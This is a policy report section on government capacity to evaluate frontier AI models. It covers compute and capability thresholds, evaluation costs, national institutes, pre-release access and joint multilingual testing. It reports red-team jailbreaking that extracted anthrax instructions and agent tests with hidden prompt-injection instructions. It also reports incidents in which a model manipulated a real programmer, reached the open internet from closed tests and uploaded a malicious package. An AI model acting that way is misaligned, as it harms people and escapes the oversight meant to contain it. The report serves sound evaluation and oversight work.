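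More help with practice and documentation therefore seems better than easier grading, especially for laboratories that already find most of the chemicals. The OPCW could also give newcomers more chances to fail without penalty. It already allows ungraded trials, and Morocco's police laboratory and Poland's suspended laboratory each used one in the 58th test to show that they could identify all the chemicals.

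Nigeria's customs service can use the laboratory now, without waiting for the OPCW to designate it, if officers at the ports send samples. A sample from a full drum is easier to identify than the traces in the OPCW's tests.

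## Which governments can evaluate frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Deciding whether one is dangerous enough to control takes access as well as skill. A chemist can take a sample from a drum to find out what it contains, but a frontier model normally stays on computers that its developer controls, often in another country. A government can use the model as a paying customer does, but it can examine the model closely only if the developer cooperates or has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2026 even Britain, whose evaluators are among the best funded in the world, could not count on access.

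### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold classifies a model by the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties such as testing the model for dangers. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model does not belong in that class.

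The sum behind the figure is simple:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Only the developer knows what percentage of their top speed the chips averaged. At 40%, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations and the model is just inside the class, but at 35% the total is about 0.91 × 10²⁵ and the model is outside it.

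Applying this rule takes only arithmetic, so it suits a state with no evaluators. But the official depends on the developer's figures, much as a customs officer without a laboratory depends on the tariff code in the declaration. A state that hosts the data centre could check the figures against chip purchases and electricity bills, but a state where people merely use the model has only outside estimates to check them against. False figures would matter mostly for models near the threshold, and the leading models are probably far above it.

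The larger weakness of a compute threshold is that computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one. A threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, even if developers report their figures honestly.

A capability threshold classifies a model by what it can do. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

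The United States government now also has a capability threshold, which covers hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified set of tests.

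A state with no evaluators cannot apply either of these thresholds. It could copy the wording into its own law, but it would have to accept someone else's finding on each model. It could not even read the test for the American threshold.

Capability thresholds are also hard to apply for states that have evaluators. Evaluators cannot buy a reference standard for a CB-2 model, so they compare a new model with older models or with people working unaided, and then judge whether the difference is large enough. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic took protective measures against CB-2 risks for its Mythos 5 model while judging that the model fell short of CB-2. The essay proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model eases each obstacle to making a weapon. These levels would give governments more to act on, but someone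 would have to test for each one.

### What a capability evaluation needs

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Evaluators need access to the model both with and without its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while testing without them shows what someone could get by stealing the weights or bypassing the refusals.

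There are usually ways to get past a model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes staff at Britain's AI Security Institute sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The staff also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A government with only a public subscription could try the same, but it would struggle to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.

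Evaluators also need computing power to repeat hard tasks many times, because a model may succeed only occasionally. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the British institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The table shows the chance that evaluators would see at least one success at several hypothetical success rates.

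| True success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% |

An evaluator who can afford only three attempts would probably report that a model with a 5% success rate cannot do the task, but a criminal with more money could keep trying. A larger budget also lets a model work on a problem for longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A poor state's evaluations will therefore tend to err on the side of calling a model safe, just as a weak drug laboratory tends to report "not identified".

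A government that can pay for computing still needs people skilled at elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. This includes finding good prompts, connecting the model to suitable tools and noticing when a fault in the test made it fail. Few people outside AI developers do this well. The British institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A government in a poorer country would compete for the same people.

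Evaluating what a model can do in biology or hacking requires specialists in that field. The most direct test of whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to watch people try with and without it, but this is slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

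That result is reassuring about those models and those novices, but a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. If 5 of 76 unaided people and 10 of 76 aided people finished the work, the success rate would be twice as high with the model, yet the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. A government that wanted a similar answer for each new model would need a laboratory, a safe set of tasks, well over a hundred volunteers and several months each time.

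Secure premises matter because a capable model can do real damage during a test. In late July 2026 the British institute made 122 test runs with seven models on two simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In one case Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. In September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be closed. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. If these two organisations cannot reliably contain their tests, a new institute with ten staff probably shouldn't start by asking for a model without safeguards.

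Finally, test results go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the British institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. If a testing team needs half a year to get permission, hire specialists and write a report, the report will describe a model that developers have already surpassed.

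According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute recommends that bodies short of time, computing power, access and expertise first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. It then advises running light tests and going deeper only where those give a signal. This is sensible, but light tests are the most likely to miss a model's rare successes.

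### The national bodies compared

Britain, the United States and the European Union publish enough for a rough comparison.

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: CAISSI | European Union: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | over 100 technical staff | no recent public figure | 36 on the team that began enforcement |
| Money | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | about $10 million in 2026 | no separate public figure |
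| Testing | leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | two models in September 2026, through the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Can it demand a model? | no | no | yes, since August 2026 |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. The Star puts its government funding at £360 million, which must be a total over several years. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It has no regulatory power, so it reports the problems to the companies and hopes they fix them.

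The American centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was renamed after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. Its budget is about a ninth of the British institute's, but that understates what the US government can do, because the NSA and other agencies pay for their own experts. The centre now leads the unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, while the NSA is responsible for the classified threshold for hacking.

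The EU's position is nearly the reverse of Britain's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk, and the Act lets it examine those models instead of relying on what companies tell it. But its staff for the job is tiny. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the number at 36 and notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is not a large organisation.

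Current staff numbers, budgets and counts of models tested don't seem to be public in comparable form for China, Japan, Singapore, India and Kenya. The Star lists the first four among the countries that have formed institutes similar to Britain's. China's is best understood as an association of existing research bodies. China is also the only one of the five whose companies build models close to the American ones, so its evaluators can deal with developers under their own government's authority, which Japan's or India's cannot do with Anthropic or OpenAI.

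NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members of the international network of government institutes, which runs joint tests: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India are not on the list, and Kenya is the only African member. Membership gives a state a say in methods and some practice, but outsiders can infer little from it about whether the state could evaluate a frontier model alone.

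Singapore has written guidance on testing whole AI systems, meaning the products people use, including their models, data and tools. This approach is practical for a small state because a government can test a hospital's chatbot with the hospital's permission, even if the model's developer in California objects.

### Who gets to test before release

Five companies have agreed to let the American centre test models before public release. The centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow tests in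 classified settings.

The June executive order added a second channel, through which a developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars reading these provisions as a compulsory licence. The administration finalised the details in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies that month. Even the United States therefore tests models with developers' consent, although companies that hope for government contracts have good reason to give it.

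Outside the United States, access in 2026 varied from model to model.

| Model | Who could test it |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | American bodies and Britain's institute |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Britain's institute in July, ENISA from September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | American bodies before release, but not Britain's institute; ENISA had no access in mid-September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Britain's institute before release, ENISA within about a week after it |

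Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but restricted it to selected organisations because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States that got the model for safety testing, and it published findings within six days of the announcement. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office talked to Anthropic about how the model works but could not test it. Gizmodo's *European cyber agencies feel left out of Anthropic's spooky AI party* quotes the Dutch cybersecurity agency as calling the impact of the flaws "difficult to verify without technical details". Both countries have chemists who can identify a nerve agent from traces in soil, but their governments learned what Mythos Preview could do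 mostly from Anthropic and the British.

The EU took five months to get a Mythos model, although Anthropic agreed in principle in June. Thirty members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission in May asking for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Commission hasn't said whether it got access because of those powers. OpenAI gave ENISA its model within about a week, so the wait for Mythos seems to have depended more on the company than on the law. Nobody has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a version with strict safeguards could make the model look much less capable than it is.

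The developer's own government can also block access to a model. In June, Washington imposed export restrictions that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. A Norwegian research centre that analysed the models in June worked from the system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google to see how much an outsider could verify.

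In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, reportedly the first time a developer had done this with a major model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations got early access and that Anthropic gave no public reason. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". He expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset.

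McBride may be right about the trend, but a single withheld model is weak evidence for it. OpenAI gave the institute pre-release access to GPT-6 Astra that same month. Anthropic's system card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, has a section on testing by the British institute, which suggests that Anthropic restored its access. The episode does show that a developer can leave out the world's most experienced government evaluator and still release its model on schedule.

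Models with published weights are an exception. Anyone with enough computing power can download one, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like. The American centre did not need an agreement with the Chinese company Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2, whose weights came out in June 2026. Open models are not far behind closed ones. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites a gap of 3.3% between the best of each on a popular ranking, though such rankings are a poor measure of dangerous abilities. A state that could test only open models would still learn roughly what closed models had been able to do some months earlier.

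### Companies as their own judges

Despite this testing, developers still make most of the important decisions. Anthropic alone decides whether a Claude model has reached CB-1 or CB-2. It writes the definitions, runs or commissions the tests, weighs the results and chooses the safeguards.

Anthropic's findings for the Mythos models show how much judgement this takes. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion for its successor "with some uncertainty". In November it found that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

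The November evidence came largely from exercises in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in an exercise on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

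The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these reports in detail, agreed with the conclusion, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The lack of a passing score fixed beforehand is the main difficulty for any other government, because two honest evaluators can reach opposite determinations from the same results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the previous model's determination had also rested mostly on that model's failures in exercises with people, because Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May. These exercises are expensive to repeat, so few governments could check the finding even if they had the model.

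A developer has a commercial interest in staying below its own thresholds, but it also has the best access, the most computing power and the staff who know the model best. Anthropic has not used its CB-2 findings as a reason to drop protections. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone and gives Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, only to organisations it has vetted. So a company also decides which hospitals and water utilities in other countries may use the stronger tool to defend themselves.

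Outside evaluators can test a developer's judgement if the developer shows them enough evidence. METR, an independent evaluator in California, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

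That worry is reasonable, but a government that reads METR's report still has to trust METR on the most important part. In the OPCW's system, by contrast, an accused state can see the data behind a finding and have its own chemists dispute them.

METR's report also bears on Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had declined to apply this threshold in the system card for Mythos 5.2. On 10 November, a day after releasing the model, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements may rest on different readings of the same rule. If a foreign regulator had copied Anthropic's finding into its own register on the day of the release, the entry could have been out of date the next day.

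### Whether concentration is a problem

Copies of a model are identical, so one good evaluation could serve every country where people use it, whereas every drum of chemicals needs its own test because its contents may differ. This favours concentrating evaluation capacity. If twenty governments each built an institute the size of Britain's, together they would spend more than £1.3 billion a year, mostly to answer the same questions about the same few models. They would also need some 2,000 technical staff, when Britain finds it hard to recruit a hundred.

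Security is another reason it seems better to have a few careful evaluators than many careless ones. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, and each additional site that holds one is another place it could be stolen from. The tests can also be dangerous to publish, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains much of what a weapon-maker would want to know. Britain's institute keeps a lot of its research private for a reason like this.

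A government without its own evaluators would have to rely on findings by a foreign company or intelligence agency when deciding whether to enforce controls on a model. It could not tell whether a finding that a model fell below the control threshold was honest or self-serving. The country whose agencies judge the models is also home to the companies that sell them, and few states would accept that arrangement for chemical weapons.

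States may also reasonably disagree about which models to restrict. A model that slightly raises the risk of a cyberattack may be tolerable in a country with well-defended banks but not in one where everybody relies on a single payment system. An evaluator's finding about the model may hold in both countries but justify a restriction only in the second. As with new drugs, states can more safely rely on each other's findings than on each other's decisions.

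Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that governments should make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth". The United States or the EU could do this. If a small country demanded access to every model before release, developers would probably not sell there, and its residents would still use the models through foreign services. To gain bargaining power, it would have to join a larger group or rely on an international evaluator of the kind that several proposals describe.

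Most countries can't build a British-style institute, and they probably don't need one. A team of five or ten could apply a compute threshold, read system cards critically as the Norwegian centre did, test open-weight models and check the AI products that the country's hospitals and banks buy. Such a team could not have determined whether Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but it could have told ministers that the finding was Anthropic's own and that the company had published no score that would have changed it.

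## Joint AI testing by the international network of government institutes

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union have been testing AI models together since late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations in the mission statement that launched it that November. The network has no power to decide whether a model is controlled. Kenya is its only African member.

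In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute listed the original ten members, so no one seems to have joined since the launch.

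The network published joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and there does not seem to have been a fourth. None of them classified a model as controlled or uncontrolled, or graded an institute. The members mainly wanted to learn why testers get different results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the July 2025 exercise focused on improving methods, "not ranking models".

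According to NIST, the United States founded the network. It took part in the 2024 exercise but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, so those exercises lacked the government with the earliest access to most frontier models. NIST says American participation aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence". China, the other country with leading developers, is unlikely to join on those terms.

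### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. They used public tests, including one of school maths problems and one of reading comprehension in which some questions had no answer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

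| Institute | School maths, correct answers | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The maths scores at first differed by more than five points. The institutes compared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on answer length, which can cut a model off before it finishes its reasoning. After the institutes aligned both, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, so roughly three in five of the mistakes it first recorded had come from the test rather than the model.

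The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. These two teams each reported a margin of error of less than half a point, so a minister who saw only one result would have thought it very precise, but those margins do not include the effect of the tester's choices.

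If a law had controlled every model that scored 80 or more on this reading test, Llama would have been controlled according to the Americans but not according to the British and the Singaporeans, though nobody had made a mistake. A real threshold would be based on a dangerous ability instead of reading, but the difficulty would be the same.

Fixing the instructions in law as well as the score would make results easier to repeat, but instructions that work well for one model may work poorly for another, so a dangerous model could get a low score. It seems better to give most weight to the highest score that a competent tester obtains, because a tester is more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there. The main exceptions are models that saw the questions during training or found a way to cheat.

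The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Safety tests in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested models' safeguards, not their capabilities, in ten languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests, both on slightly different computing set-ups. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language marked the answers.

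Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that on average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, against 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

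When an answer in English and its counterpart in another language got different marks, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the difference came from the judgement of the people marking them. This is fairly good evidence that language changes a model's behaviour, although most results came from a single run.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. Canada's team, which worked on Cantonese, marked the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would not have been wrong there. As with the orphines, institutes that agree on what a model did may still correctly disagree on whether it broke the rules.

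### Tests of AI agents

An AI agent plans a course of action and uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry it out. Nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise to test agents. Singapore led the tests on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the tests on hacking.

In Singapore's part of the joint testing, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the safe response was to refuse. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives average pass rates of about 46% for Model A, a large closed model, and 23% for Model B, a smaller open one.

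These rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. In English, agents also failed about 30% of harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. In Farsi, many of the translated tools broke, so the models often began a harmful task but could not finish it. A tester who counted only completed frauds would have missed these attempts. Canada's team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

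South Korea's team compared marks for the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 112 answers that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while only nine failed in English and passed in Korean. The English pass rates that members reported for Model A also differed, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable answers differently. The chapters by Canada, South Korea and France give 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%.

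For the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two public sets of exercises. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The American centre did not take part, although it had written the code for the harder set. Models E and F succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts on the easier set, and in about 10% and 8% on the harder one. A rule that controlled any model that succeeded in at least half of its hacking attempts would have caught both models or neither, depending on which set the tester chose.

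Model F also had mixed results on 45 of the 79 easier tasks, succeeding on some of its ten attempts at each and failing on others. Anyone setting a capability threshold would have to specify whether a model meets it by succeeding once or by its average over many attempts.

Each attempt had a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved, though Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

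Problems with the test setup caused some of the failures. A search for error messages found signs of trouble with the test computers in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Stronger models might have worked around these problems, but the problems mostly made the models look less capable than they were.

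Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's detailed analyses consistently show this, but its list of key findings attributes the fall to Model F. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a short official summary, repeats the error. An evaluator who relied on the summary would be careful about temperature when testing Model F rather than Model E.

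### Automated graders

A large test produces more answers than people can mark, so evaluators often use another AI model to mark them. In the February 2025 exercise, this automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In many of these disagreements, a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

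Grading agents was harder. The two graders in the July 2025 exercise disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were usually, but not always, too lenient. On 25 English tasks with hidden malicious instructions, Japan's annotators passed 21 of one model's attempts, while one grader passed seven. On 25 harmless tasks, the same grader passed 18 of the other model's attempts, while the annotators passed seven. Making this grader stricter would have brought it closer to the annotators on the harmless tasks but moved it further from them on the tasks with malicious instructions.

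An automated grader is best treated as a presumptive test, with people checking a sample of its marks. But human marking is less conclusive than confirmatory analysis in a chemistry laboratory. The annotators debated whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

The automated graders' judgments differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated grading would therefore be least trustworthy for the governments that would gain most from it, those whose citizens speak such languages and that can't afford many annotators.

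### What Kenya gained

In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's team wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated the test material into Kiswahili and marked the results. Some of its tasks involved M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service, which Singapore's team replaced with an Indian equivalent for the Hindi version. Without Kenya, the test set would have reflected less of how people in East Africa lose money to fraud.

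| July 2025 exercise | Kiswahili | Average across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, pass rate | 51% | 46% |
| Model B, pass rate | 20% | 23% |
| Grader C, disagreement with people | 38% | 23% |
| Grader D, disagreement with people | 42% | 28% |

The models behaved about as well in Kiswahili as in the other languages, but the graders did much worse. Grader D's developer lists only English as a supported language. Without Kenyan annotators, the Kiswahili results would have depended on graders that disagreed with people about 40% of the time. The Kenyan team also noticed that Model A, the safer of the two, would share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

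Kenya therefore gained practice in designing tasks and marking agents, some influence over the tests, and evidence about a language that richer members had little reason to study. But Singapore ran the models in this part of the exercise, and Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests. The published accounts do not show Kenya running a model itself or gaining access to an unreleased one. They give no evidence that Kenya could now decide whether a frontier model had crossed a capability threshold.

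Some members can supplement a small institute with other experts from their own country. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including a national research agency and specialist AI and security firms. Kenya presumably has fewer such organisations to draw on.

The exercises also gave Kenya no result that it could show to another government, whereas Nigeria's chemists can show their OPCW grades. Grading the institutes would be difficult. The organisers of a chemical test know which chemicals they put in the sample, but nobody knows a model's true ability beforehand, so graders could only compare an institute's result with the best that others had achieved.

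The lack of grades helped the members learn from one another. In a graded test, Singapore's 89.9% would have counted as its result, and institutes abroad might have kept their methods private. Instead, three institutes shared their code and found the problem.

### The 2026 guidance

In February 2026 the network published what its members had agreed on after meeting in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should:

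- set clear objectives before they start
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- match the test conditions to the purpose, such as best-case ability or everyday use
- check the quality of results even when resources are short
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

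The members left five questions open: whether evaluations should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. Neither list covers what score should place a model in a controlled class.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automated grading, and much of it addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. It recommends that evaluators record the computing provider, because different providers can run versions of the same model with different abilities. It also recommends that they document whether safeguards were on, check automated grades against human grades and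 read the transcripts of failed attempts.

The document also warns against tuning the instructions on the same questions used for the final score, because this can make a model look better than it is. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

Reserving some questions for the final score is good practice, but it leaves few questions for that score when the test is small. If an evaluator reserves 25 of 100 questions and the model gets 21 right, it scores 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 94%. This interval shows how much the score could vary with a different set of similar questions, and a threshold of 80% would fall well inside it. Narrowing the interval to about two points either side would take roughly 1,300 questions for the final score alone.

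The guidance excludes the evaluations that matter most for assessing dangerous capabilities: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, trials of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and assessments that need specialist knowledge. It also does not explain how to interpret results. A new institute could follow all of it and still be unable to apply a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2.

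The document acknowledges that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, but does not say what they should prioritise. France's institute addressed this question in a post that the AI Security Institute summarised. It advises evaluators to begin with the decision at stake and light tests, which would point a small government towards questions it can answer, such as whether a chatbot for its clinics works in Swahili. It also asks evaluators to state the limits of their work, which matters most when a light test finds nothing.

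Canada's contribution is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It recommends that evaluators be open by default, including about any ties to the developer, but withhold test questions that contain dangerous knowledge (such as how to make a weapon) and working methods for getting past safeguards. It also recommends withholding a large share of ordinary test questions so that developers cannot train models on them.

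The Canadian post also suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand a result, developers would learn about the flaws they need to fix, and trusted bodies such as governments and the network's members could get more sensitive material under controls. This is sensible for security, but it makes membership more valuable. The ten members would have an established claim to the details, while a government outside the network might have to accept a finding about a dangerous capability without seeing the questions used to test for it.

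The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. Britain and Canada also agreed separately in October 2026 to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If a larger member offered Kenya's institute similar exchanges, they could help it more than another set of translated prompts.

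## Options for shared international testing

The joint exercises gave the AI institutes better methods, but no government could use the results to decide whether a model was controlled. International testing can also provide services that help states more directly with such decisions. The table lists five, ordered by how much work they save a state.

| Service | What a weak state gains | What it must still do itself |
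|---|---|---|
| Common test materials, such as reference standards or shared sets of questions | Results it can compare with other countries' | Find the item, run the tests, interpret them and apply its law |
| Graded proficiency tests | Early warning of mistakes and, if the grades are public, a record that others can check | Employ the staff, keep the laboratory running and correct the mistakes |
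| Analysis on request | An identification it could not make | Pick out the item, get it to the testers and apply its law |
| Mutual recognition of results | Free use of tests that others have already run | Check that the tested item matches the one it has, and apply its law |
| Binding determinations | A decision that needs no chemist or evaluator | Notice the item and enforce the decision |

Shared reference standards and graded tests help only states that already have a laboratory, because a standard is useless without an instrument and UNODC can grade only the laboratories that send in results. States with no laboratory most need analysis on request, but few bodies offer it. The OPCW's designated laboratories work for the OPCW, and the EU customs laboratories are unusual in offering to test other countries' samples.

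The binding international decisions that governments have accepted mostly apply to whole substances. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can place a nitazene under control for all members of the 1961 treaty, but no international body rules on whether a particular tablet contains it. For AI, the EU comes closest to binding international decisions, because the European Commission can decide for all 27 member states whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

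### The nuclear laboratories

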